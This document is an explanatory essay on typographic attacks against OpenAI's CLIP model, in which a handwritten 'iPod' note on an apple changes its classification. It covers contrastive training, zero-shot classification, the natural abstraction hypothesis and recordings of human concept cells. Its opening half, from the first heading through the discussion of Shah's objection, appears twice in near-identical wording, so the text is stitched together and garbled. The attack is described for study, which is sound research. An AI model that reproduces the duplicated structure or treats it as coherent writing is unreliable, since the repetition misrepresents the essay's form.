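# Typographic attacks and multimodal neurons in CLIP: do they show humanlike or foreign concepts?

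## How CLIP names pictures, and the apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP is a neural network that scores how well a picture and a piece of text go together. OpenAI announced it in January 2021. Two months later, a team there stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple that CLIP had classified correctly. CLIP now classified the picture as an iPod. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, described the new answer in his *Alignment Newsletter* as one of "near certainty", and according to Gizmodo CLIP was more confident with the note on the apple than without it.

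Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported the trick in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and called it a typographic attack. Someone places a misleading word in a picture, and the model reports the word instead of the object. The researchers remarked that a six-year-old could carry one out. The weakness persists. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on typographic attacks against household robots, cites a test of 99 models in which misleading words cut accuracy by 26% on average.

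The 2021 paper was mainly about multimodal neurons, units in CLIP that respond to one subject in photographs, in drawings and in pictures of its written name, much as certain neurons in the human brain do. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the network was learning to read. The team reasoned that if its units reacted so strongly to text, handwriting alone might be enough to change its answers, and this led to the attack. The paper therefore reports both a striking likeness to human concepts and a mistake that no person would make, and the team traces both to the same units.

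### Two encoders and a matching exercise

Most image classifiers before CLIP learned from a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled pictures, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate, and a model trained on its usual 1,000 categories can answer only with those. OpenAI instead gathered 400 million images from the web with the text that people had already put next to them. According to its January 2021 announcement, CLIP was trained to pick, from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets of text, the one that came with a given image. OpenAI expected that a network could do this well only by learning to recognise many things and associate them with their names.

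CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a snippet of text into a list of the same length. Each list, called an embedding, can be treated as an arrow from a common starting point. CLIP compares a picture with a text by the angle between their arrows, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle.

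Training adjusts both encoders together so that a picture and its own caption end up pointing in similar directions. In notation close to that of *CyCLIP* (2022), a later paper that modifies CLIP's training, take a batch of $N$ pairs, with images $I_1, \dots, I_N$ and texts $T_1, \dots, T_N$. Write $f_I$ and $f_T$ for the two encoders and $s_{jk}$ for the cosine similarity between $f_I(I_j)$ and $f_T(T_k)$. Training then minimises

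$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]
$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image $j$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it gives to the true image for caption $j$, out of all the images. The network also learns the temperature $\tau$, which sets how sharply a difference in similarity turns into a difference in probability. The objective is called "contrastive" because raising the similarity of a true pair lowers the loss, while raising the similarity of a false pair increases it. The loss would be $\ln 32{,}768$, or about 10.4, if the network scored all 32,768 candidates alike, and near zero if it scored every true pair far above its rivals.

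OpenAI had also tried training the network to produce the caption itself. It dropped this approach because, in small and medium-sized experiments, the contrastive objective was 4 to 10 times more efficient at learning to classify ImageNet pictures.

What matters for the apple is how little the objective specifies. It rewards any feature of a picture that helps to pick out the right text. If the caption repeats a word that is visible in the picture, then reading the word is as good a way of finding the caption as recognising the object, and perhaps a better one. The formula has no term that distinguishes the two. (How often web captions do repeat visible words is a question about the training data.)

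### Zero-shot classification, with numbers

CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was not specifically trained to classify, a method called zero-shot classification. To separate photos of dogs from photos of cats, a user writes two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", runs both through the text encoder, and checks which caption's embedding is closer to the picture's. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that such classifiers are trained on.

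Suppose someone gives CLIP the picture of the labelled apple and two captions. The numbers here are invented for illustration. "A photo of an iPod" has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the picture, and "a photo of a Granny Smith" has 0.25. As angles, that is about 74.3 and 75.5 degrees, so the two captions are almost equally far from the picture and neither is close to it. CLIP multiplies each similarity by 100 (this is $1/\tau$ in the released models), which gives scores of 27 and 25, and turns the scores into probabilities:

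$$
P(\text{iPod}) = \frac{e^{27}}{e^{27} + e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88
$$

The Granny Smith gets the remaining 12%. This split comes from a difference of 0.02 in similarity, a little over one degree of angle. A difference of 0.01 would give a split of 73 to 27, and 0.05 would give better than 99 to 1. The "near certainty" about the iPod is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scale turns a modest lead in similarity into a large lead in probability.

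The percentages also depend on which captions someone chose to include, because CLIP divides 100% among them and has no way to answer "none of these" or "both". If we add a third caption to the example, "a photo of an apple with a note on it", with a similarity of 0.29, the probabilities become about 87% for the apple with the note, 12% for the iPod and 2% for the plain Granny Smith. The iPod drops from 88% to 12% although the picture and its similarity to the iPod caption have not changed.

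That example is made up, but the effect is real and can be large. In one test for bias, OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of people and a list of labels that included a few offensive ones, such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP gave those offensive labels to about 32% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to about 9%. The wording of a label matters too. ImageNet has a class named "crane", which could mean the bird or the machine, and OpenAI warned that CLIP's classifiers sometimes need trial and error with phrasing to work well.

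CLIP compares the captions with a single embedding for the whole picture. In the version that Goh and colleagues studied most closely, the image encoder computes features at many positions across the picture, then merges them into this embedding by a weighted sum. The fruit and the note both contribute to that sum.

### Two readings of the apple

In its post on the multimodal neurons, OpenAI took them as a clue to "a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems", namely abstraction. On this reading, the apple's wrong label is a side effect of something the network does well. A photograph of an iPod and the written word "iPod" have almost no pixels in common, and the only good reason to treat them alike is that they are about the same thing. People make this connection too, and someone who sees the note on the apple will think of iPods whether they want to or not.

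But a person who reads the label will not take the apple for a music player. People treat a thing's name as pointing to the thing, not as an example of it, and nobody looking for a dog would be satisfied with a sign that says "dog". So the other reading is that CLIP's concepts are foreign, and that what looks like our concept of an iPod is a category that includes iPods and the word "iPod" equally. The difference is hard to notice in most pictures because labels are usually correct. Typographic attacks can show it by making the word and the object disagree.

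It is hard to choose between these readings from the apple alone, because both predict that the note will pull the answer toward "iPod". In its post, OpenAI says that CLIP's neurons generalise "across the literal and the iconic" and that this may be a weakness as well as a strength. The paper is more cautious. It avoids the term "concept neurons", which neuroscientists have used for similar cells in the brain, because the term might lead people to read too much into the units. Its authors prefer to think of each unit as the visual version of a topic, responding to whatever tends to come up in the same conversation.

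### Why it matters for AI alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, which is easier if the systems have the concepts people use to state their intentions. The hope that they will is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?* splits into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it, and that these compact summaries are the concepts people use. The second is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

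The hypothesis is mostly the work of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher whom Filan (2022) interviewed about it. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that ordinary deep learning would produce aligned AI without any special effort. In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he argued that if natural abstraction basically works, one could translate most human concepts faithfully into the internal terms of a strong AI. He gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that the pessimistic view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, is right on this point.

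CLIP is a convenient test case because it names things and researchers can look inside it. But it was trained on captions that people wrote, so if its concepts resemble ours, it may have picked them up from our language. We would then learn little from the resemblance about a system trained without human descriptions. Signs of foreign concepts would be more informative, because CLIP had every opportunity to learn ours.

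### Three claims that people run together

Accounts of the apple tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that CLIP links the word with the thing, that it cannot tell them apart, and that its concepts are not ours.

CLIP almost certainly links words with the things they name, since the "iPod" note would otherwise have no effect. Correct labels have an effect too. Stanislav Fort, whose experiment Shah summarised in the same newsletter, added a handwritten label with the name of the true class to each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as deer. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. CLIP uses the written word as evidence about the class, so whether a label helps or hurts depends on whether it is correct.

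It is much less clear whether CLIP can tell the word from the thing. Shah objected to the suggestion that CLIP was being stupid. He argued that the test required CLIP to complete a caption with one ImageNet class, and no ImageNet class means "apple with a note on it", so CLIP might have "known" what was in the picture but had no way to show it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied with links to demonstrations in which better-worded captions made the attacks much less effective, and Shah took this as confirmation. I think Shah was right about the test but drew his conclusion a little too quickly.

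## How CLIP names pictures, and the apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP is a neural network that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI announced it in January 2021. Two months later, a team there took a Granny Smith apple that CLIP had classified correctly and stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. CLIP then classified the picture as an iPod. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, wrote in his *Alignment Newsletter* that it did so with "near certainty", and Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in its answer with the note than without it.

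Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described this trick in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and called it a typographic attack. Someone places a misleading word in a picture, and the model labels the picture with that word instead of the object. They remarked that a six-year-old could carry out such an attack. The weakness persists. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on typographic attacks against household robots, cites a test of 99 models in which misleading words cut accuracy by 26% on average.

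The 2021 paper was mainly about multimodal neurons, units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name, much as certain neurons in the human brain do. The attack grew out of that research. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the network was learning to read, and the team reasoned that if its units reacted so strongly to text, handwriting alone might change its answers. The team traced both the likeness to human concepts and a mistake that no person would make to the same units. Understanding what that could mean requires knowing how CLIP chooses a name for a picture.

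### Two encoders and a matching exercise

Most image classifiers before CLIP learned from a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled pictures, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate, and a model trained on its usual 1,000 categories can answer only with those. OpenAI instead gathered 400 million images from the web, each paired with text that people had already put next to it. *CLIP*, OpenAI's January 2021 announcement, describes training the network to pick, from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets of text, the one that came with a given image. The developers expected that a network could do this well only by learning to recognise many things and associate them with their names.

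CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a snippet of text into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be thought of as an arrow from a common starting point. CLIP compares a picture with a text by the angle between their arrows, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

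Training adjusts both encoders together so that a picture and its own caption end up pointing in similar directions. In notation close to that of *CyCLIP* (2022), a later paper that modifies CLIP's training, take a batch of $N$ pairs, with images $I_1, \dots, I_N$ and texts $T_1, \dots, T_N$. Write $f_I$ and $f_T$ for the two encoders and $s_{jk}$ for the cosine similarity between $f_I(I_j)$ and $f_T(T_k)$. Training then minimises

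$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]
$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the true caption of image $j$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the true image for caption $j$, out of all the images. The temperature $\tau$, which the network learns along with its weights, sets how sharply a difference in similarity turns into a difference in probability. Raising the similarity of a true pair lowers the loss, and raising the similarity of a false pair increases it, which is why the objective is called "contrastive". The loss would be $\ln 32{,}768$, or about 10.4, if the network scored all 32,768 candidates alike, and near zero if it scored every true pair far above the false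 ones.

OpenAI first trained a network to produce the caption itself, but had trouble scaling this up. In small and medium-sized experiments, the contrastive objective was 4 to 10 times more efficient at learning to classify ImageNet pictures.

What matters for the apple is how little the objective specifies. It rewards any feature of a picture that helps to pick out the right text. If the caption repeats a word that is visible in the picture, then reading the word is as good a way of finding the caption as recognising the object, and perhaps a better one. The formula has no term that distinguishes the two. (How often web captions do repeat visible words is a question about the training data.)

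### Zero-shot classification, with numbers

CLIP can classify pictures into categories it was not specifically trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. To tell photos of dogs from photos of cats, a user writes two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", runs both through the text encoder, and picks the caption whose embedding is closer to the picture's. This way, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

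Suppose someone gives CLIP the picture of the labelled apple and two captions. The numbers here are purely illustrative. "A photo of an iPod" has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the picture, and "a photo of a Granny Smith" has 0.25. As angles, that is about 74.3 and 75.5 degrees, so the two captions are almost equally far from the picture and neither is close to it. CLIP multiplies each similarity by 100 (this is $1/\tau$ in the released models), which gives scores of 27 and 25, and turns the scores into probabilities:

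$$
P(\text{iPod}) = \frac{e^{27}}{e^{27} + e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88
$$

The Granny Smith gets the remaining 12%. A difference of 0.02 in similarity, a little over one degree, is enough to produce a confident answer. With a difference of 0.01 the split would be 73 to 27, and with 0.05 it would be better than 99 to 1. The "near certainty" about the iPod is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it may reflect a lead of only a few hundredths in similarity.

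The percentages also depend on the list of captions, because CLIP divides 100% among the captions it is given and has no way to answer "none of these" or "both". If we add a third caption to the example, "a photo of an apple with a note on it", with a similarity of 0.29, the probabilities become about 87% for the apple with the note, 12% for the iPod and 2% for the plain Granny Smith. The iPod drops from 88% to 12% although the picture and its similarity to the iPod caption are unchanged.

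That example is hypothetical, but the choice of labels can have a large effect in practice. In one bias test, OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of people and a list of labels that included a few terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP sorted about 32% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under into those offensive categories. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to about 9%. The wording of a label matters too. ImageNet has a class named "crane", which could mean the bird or the machine, and OpenAI warned that CLIP's classifiers sometimes need trial and error with phrasing to work well.

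CLIP compares each caption with a single embedding of the whole picture. In the version that Goh and colleagues studied most closely, the image encoder first computes features at many positions across the picture, then merges them into that embedding with a weighted sum. Features from the apple and the note are therefore added together before CLIP compares the result with any caption.

### Two readings of the apple

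OpenAI's post on the multimodal neurons took them as a clue to "a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems", namely abstraction. On this reading, the apple's wrong label is a side effect of something the network does well. A photograph of an iPod and the written word "iPod" have almost no pixels in common, and the only good reason to treat them alike is that they concern the same thing. People make this connection too, and will think of iPods when they see the note on the apple, whether they want to or not.

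But that person will not mistake the fruit for a music player. For people, a thing's name refers to the thing without being an example of it, and a sign with "dog" on it would not satisfy anyone looking for a dog. So the other reading is that CLIP has organised its concepts in a foreign way, and that what looks like our concept of an iPod is really a category that includes iPods and the word "iPod" as equal members. Labels on things are usually correct, so nobody would notice the difference in most pictures. It shows only when the word and the object don't match, and typographic attacks produce such cases.

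The apple alone can't settle the matter, because both readings predict that the note will pull the answer toward "iPod". OpenAI's researchers wrote in the post that CLIP's neurons generalise "across the literal and the iconic", and that this may be both a strength and a weakness. They were more cautious in the paper, where they declined to call the units "concept neurons", a term neuroscientists have used for similar cells in the brain, because it might lead people to read too much into them. They preferred to think of each unit as the visual version of a topic, responding to things that tend to come up in the same conversation.

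### Why it matters for AI alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, which is easier if the systems have the concepts people use to state their intentions. The hope that they will is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?* splits into two claims. The first is that, for most systems in the world, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and these compact summaries are the concepts people use. The second is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

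Most people associate the hypothesis with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher whom Filan (2022) interviewed in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. In *Alignment By Default*, from 2020, Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that ordinary deep learning would produce aligned AI without special effort. In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he argued that if natural abstraction basically works, one could translate most human concepts faithfully into the internal terms of a strong AI. He gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that the pessimistic view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, is right on this point.

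CLIP is a convenient test case because it names things and we can look inside it. But it was trained on images paired with text that people wrote, so if its concepts resemble ours, they may have come from our language. The resemblance would then be little evidence about a learner that had no human descriptions of the world. Signs of foreign concepts would be stronger evidence, because they would have appeared despite training data full of human concepts.

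### Three claims that people run together

Accounts of the apple tend to mix three claims that need different evidence: that CLIP links a word with the thing it names, that it cannot tell the two apart, and that its concepts are not humanlike.

CLIP almost certainly links words to the things they name, since otherwise the note would have no effect. Correct labels affect it too. Stanislav Fort, whose experiment Shah summarised in the same newsletter, used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as deer. When he added a handwritten label with the name of the true class to each picture, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. CLIP uses the written word as evidence about the class, so whether the word helps or hurts depends on whether it is correct.

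It is much less clear whether CLIP can tell a written word from the thing it names. Shah objected at the time to the suggestion that CLIP was making a dumb mistake. CLIP had to complete a caption with one ImageNet class, and no ImageNet class means "apple with a note on it". Shah argued that CLIP might "know" what was in the picture but have no way to show it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied with links to demonstrations in which better-worded captions made the attacks much less effective, and Shah took this as confirmation.

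He was right about the test but perhaps a little quick to draw his conclusion. A caption that mentions both an apple and an iPod note can score highest just because the picture's embedding reflects both. A harder test would compare "an apple with a note reading iPod" with "an iPod with a note reading apple", since only a network that distinguishes the object from the writing could reliably choose the right caption.

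Evidence from inside such networks has a similar limit. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. When pictures had a wrong class name printed over them, a probe on the final layer could identify the printed word with more than 99% accuracy in every model tested. This shows that the word's identity is recoverable, but not that CLIP treats the word as mere writing when it matches captions.

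The claim that CLIP's concepts are not ours is broader and doesn't depend on the apple example. A network could separate every label from every object and still group the world in ways that no person would. The claim is about the network's concept geometry, meaning which embeddings lie near which. Goh and colleagues fed CLIP's image side pictures of single words and looked up each word's nearest neighbours. In an older set of word embeddings, learned from text alone, the neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium, Germany and other countries. In CLIP they were "French", "Francis", "Paris", "Les" and "Des". It isn't obvious which list is more human. "Francis" is presumably in CLIP's list for its spelling, which one could call foreign, but a person asked for the first word that "France" brings to mind might well answer "Paris" before "Belgium".

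## Recordings from human neurons: faces, drawings and written names

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's units with a kind of human neuron that neuroscientists described in 2005. These cells lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and that people need to form new memories. Some of them respond to one person across very different photographs, and a smaller number also respond to the person's written name. That proportion matters for the comparison with CLIP because popular accounts tend to describe only the best examples.

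### Electrodes in patients with epilepsy

Researchers can't put wires into a healthy person's brain, so the recordings come from people with epilepsy. Drugs fail to control the seizures in about a quarter of people with the condition, and some of them could have the tissue where the seizures start surgically removed. When scans and scalp recordings don't locate that tissue, surgeons implant thin probes and monitor the patient in hospital for a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers can thread microwires, each 40 micrometres wide, through these probes so that they stick out 3 to 5 millimetres beyond the tip. Eight wires record and a ninth serves as a reference. The doctors choose the sites for medical reasons only.

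A wire picks up the electrical spikes of several neurons at once, and software then sorts the spikes by shape. Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes on one wire in 16 minutes. One neuron, which fired 4% of the spikes, responded strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, which fired only 1%, responded to the Taj Mahal, and this response could not be seen in the unsorted recording. When the sorting can't separate the neurons, researchers call the mixture a multi-unit, and most papers count single neurons and multi-units together as "units".

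The experiments usually have two stages. In the first, the patient sees about 100 pictures, six times each, for one second at a time, and presses a key to indicate whether the picture shows a person. The pictures show celebrities, landmarks, animals and often the patient's own family, because neurons in this region respond more often to things that matter to the patient. The researchers then work out which pictures made which units fire. For the second stage, they return within a few hours with new pictures of the same people and things.

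### What counts as a response

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, counted each unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median over the picture's six showings. They treated the unit as responding to the picture if this median was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the unit's average at rest.

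For a quiet neuron, the two-spike requirement is harder to meet than the threshold of five standard deviations above baseline. The most famous unit in the study, in one patient's left hippocampus, fired an average of 0.02 spikes at rest, and five standard deviations above that was only 0.82 spikes. Photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston made it fire an average of 4.85 spikes in a 300-millisecond window.

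These conditions show that a unit is selective, which is different from showing that it responds to a person rather than to a particular photograph. For the latter, the team asked how well a unit's spike count separates the pictures of one person from all the other pictures. They lowered a threshold on the spike count step by step, plotted the share of the person's pictures above it against the share of other pictures above it, and measured the area under the curve. The area $A$ has a simple interpretation. If $r_p$ is the response to a randomly chosen picture of the person and $r_o$ the response to a randomly chosen other picture, then

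$$
A = P(r_p > r_o) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_p = r_o)
$$

so that 0.5 is what a coin toss would give and 1 is perfect separation. The patient with the Aniston unit saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed Aniston alone. That makes 7 × 80 = 560 possible pairs, and the unit's area of 1.00 means that the Aniston picture drew more spikes in practically all of them. The team then repeated the calculation for 99 sets of seven randomly chosen pictures. They called a unit invariant if its area was larger than all 99 of the random ones.

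The test is slightly biased in the units' favor, because the team applied it only to people or things that had already made the unit fire at least once. A unit that responded to one of three pictures of a person, and to the other two no more than to any random picture, would have an area of about 0.67. But this bias can't explain the results, since the lowest area among the units that passed was 0.76 and the median was 0.94.

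### Aniston, Berry and the written names

The team recorded from 993 units in eight patients, over 21 sessions. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 passed the test for invariance. Among the 51, 38 responded to a person, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

The Aniston unit fired to all seven pictures of her alone, but not to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient's hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters "Halle Berry". It did not respond to other drawings, or to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. A multi-unit fired to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House.

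Of the recorded units, the Berry unit most resembles what OpenAI's researchers later reported in CLIP, but it was unusual. Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Only eight of the 132 responsive units (6%) responded to a person or thing and to its written name, but not to other names. Six of the eight were in the hippocampus.

Quian Quiroga and three colleagues added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded from more than 750 neurons in seven patients, and presented each person or object as three different pictures, a printed name and a spoken one. One neuron fired to Oprah Winfrey in all these forms, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom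 the patient had not met before the study, so the responses must have formed within a day or two. "What matters for the human is the concept, not how you trigger the concept," Quian Quiroga said in ABC News' *Do You Have Brain Cells Devoted to Oprah?*

That is a fair description of the Winfrey neuron but too strong for the region as a whole. In a later review, *Plugging in to Human Memory*, Quian Quiroga (2019) estimated that among neurons that respond to a person's picture, about half in the hippocampus and 20–30% in the amygdala also respond to the person's name. He describes two neurons recorded on the same wire in one patient's amygdala. One fired to three pictures of a researcher called Arne and to his written and spoken name. The other fired to pictures of the actor Michael Douglas but not significantly to his name.

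### The invariance criterion

These studies rely on the same reasoning as the case of the iPod and its written name. A cell that responds to a photograph of Halle Berry, a pencil drawing of her and her written name, and to little else, is unlikely to be responding to how they look. The invariance criterion applies this reasoning to any system. Under this criterion, a system has an abstract concept of a thing if it responds in the same way to a photograph of it, a drawing of it and its written name.

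Quian Quiroga and colleagues claimed less than this in 2005. By invariance they meant only that different pictures of a person activate a unit "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely". They treated the response to names as an extreme case of abstraction, and concluded that their data were compatible with an abstract representation of identity. They did not propose a test that a machine could pass. (Whether the criterion is necessary or sufficient for having a concept is a question for the philosophical argument.)

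The criterion must also require selectivity, because a neuron that fired at everything would respond alike to Berry's face and Berry's name. Under Quian Quiroga's 2019 definition, concept cells respond very selectively to well-known people or things, across different pictures and even names, and regardless of context.

This may sound like the "grandmother cell", a term that Jerry Lettvin introduced in 1969 for an imaginary neuron that is active only when you see or think of your grandmother. Lettvin was making fun of the idea. A brain with one neuron per concept would run out of neurons, and the loss of a single cell would wipe out a grandmother. (The neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski had proposed something similar in earnest in 1967, under the name "gnostic" neurons.)

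Concept cells differ from grandmother cells in that many neurons respond to each person, and each neuron probably responds to several people or things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues pointed out that some of their units responded to more than one person. They also had only about half an hour with each patient and fewer than a hundred pictures. They argued that if each neuron responded to exactly one thing, they would almost never have found the right picture for it, yet 132 of 993 units responded to at least one picture.

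Roy (2013) disputes this distinction in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, arguing that grandmother cells exist and are common, and citing the Winfrey neuron as evidence. But Roy only requires that a single cell encode a complex concept in an invariant way. Bowers, another defender of grandmother cells whom Roy quotes, also requires that the cell not directly contribute to representing anything else, and a neuron that responds to both Winfrey and Goldberg arguably fails that test. Much of the dispute seems to be about what "grandmother cell" means, since neither side denies what the cells do.

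### How often neurons respond to both face and name

Two later studies make it possible to say more precisely how far human neurons meet the criterion.

Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, recorded from 450 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of six patients. They used three pictures, a written name and a spoken name for each person, and presented each 30 times instead of six so that they could compare the responses statistically. They found 35 responsive units and 47 cases of a unit responding to a particular person, since some units responded to more than one. The unit responded consistently across the three pictures in 77% of these cases, to the written name in 38%, to the spoken name in 45%, and to the pictures and both names in 28%.

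In the other study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in 17 patients who learned a short story in the evening, and followed the same neurons through the night. Before the patients learned the story, the team tested which units responded to its pictures and to their written names. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 (27%) also responded to the corresponding name.

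| Study | Year | Patients | Units | Responded to pictures | Also responded to the written name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | 2005 | 8 | 993 | 132 units | 8 units (6%) |
| Rey and colleagues | 2020 | 6 | 450 | 47 cases in 35 units | 38% of cases |
| Niediek and colleagues | 2026 | 17 | 1,415 | 314 units, one picture each | 86 units (27%) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the 2005 team did not show names in every session, and Rey and colleagues applied a looser threshold to further stimuli once a unit had clearly responded to a person. The percentages also depend on which brain areas were recorded. In the sleep study, the share of picture-selective units that also responded to the name was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area that feeds into the hippocampus. The low parahippocampal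 share agrees with the earlier finding that neurons there rarely respond to names, but the order of the hippocampus and amygdala is the reverse of that in Quian Quiroga's review. Each group had only a few dozen units, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this reversal.

Still, in all three studies, most of the neurons that responded to a picture did not respond to the name. Researchers also use the term "concept cell" differently. Niediek and colleagues reserve it for the 86 units, while Quian Quiroga applies it to the Michael Douglas neuron even though its response to the name wasn't significant. By the stricter usage, about three quarters of the picture-selective units in the sleep study are not concept cells. There is even less evidence about drawings, and it consists mostly of single examples like the Berry unit.

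The 86 units do have one property that is hard to explain as a response to appearances. When the patients retold the story from memory, those in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the relevant picture came up on the screen, while there was nothing related to look at. (Units that responded only to pictures did this as well, though in the hippocampus the effect was weaker.)

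### Overlap between faces, names and associated people

Rey and colleagues combined their results with earlier ones to estimate how much the groups of active neurons overlap. The overlap is about 80% for two pictures of the same person, about 40% for a person's picture and written name, about 4% for pictures of two closely associated people, and less than 1% for two people with no particular connection.

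Earlier work suggests that a familiar person activates about 0.2% of the neurons in this region, so a picture of Bill Clinton would activate about 2,000 of every million. About 1,600 of those would also respond to another picture of him, 800 to his written name and 80 to a picture of Hillary Clinton, but fewer than 20 to a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi.

Nobody has recorded all 2,000 of those neurons, so the percentages are estimated from the probability that a unit responding to one thing also responded to another. The 80% is based on a measured probability of 0.78, and the 4% comes from De Falco and colleagues (2016). The 40% is the share of "face" neurons that respond to the name, not the share of "name" neurons that respond to the face. The researchers chose which people to test by showing pictures first, so they probably missed neurons that respond only to a name.

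Even when a neuron responds to both a person's picture and their written name, it often responds differently to each. Rey and colleagues compared pairs of stimuli that had each drawn a response from the same unit. For two pictures of the same person, the strength of the response differed significantly in 20% of pairs and its timing in 8%. For a picture and the written name, the figures were 35% and 44%. In an earlier dataset with pictures of different people who activated the same unit, they were 14% and 19%. So if a neuron fires to pictures of both Bill and Hillary Clinton, its response usually reveals little about which one the patient is looking at, and the other active neurons are needed to tell them apart. Its response is rather more likely to differ between Bill Clinton's face and his written name than between the two Clintons.

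This bears on the apple labelled "iPod". Rey and colleagues suggest that the partial overlap lets people recognise that a face and a name refer to the same person while still telling the face from the name. If they are right, the human cells link a word with the thing it names but also distinguish the two. They add that the responses probably differ because pictures and text reach these cells from very different parts of the cortex, so the difference may reflect the route the information took more than any grasp of what a name is. That might still be enough to tell a word from a thing.

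Some human neurons respond to several associated people or characters. Later tests showed that the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, take this to mean that the unit probably responded to the series and not to the actress. They also mention a cell that fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. De Falco and colleagues asked patients how closely they associated various people and things, and found that when a neuron responded to more than one, the patient tended to see them as related. The patients' ratings matched the neurons' responses better than a measure based on internet searches did, which suggests that the links come partly from personal experience.

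New associations can form very quickly. In an experiment described in Quian Quiroga's review, Ison and colleagues (2015) found a neuron that responded to a person, then showed the patient a composite image of that person at a landmark. Once the patient had learned the pairing, the neuron also fired to the landmark alone, but not to landmarks paired with other people. The same happened in reverse with neurons that initially responded to a place. About 40% of the neurons extended their response in this way, and they did so abruptly, sometimes after a single showing.

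Quian Quiroga calls this result "somewhat puzzling". Almost everything is indirectly connected to everything else, so if 40% of neurons kept every new association, they would soon respond to most things. He proposes that many neurons take up an association during the task but only about a tenth of them keep it, which would bring the 40% down to the 4% that De Falco and colleagues measured.

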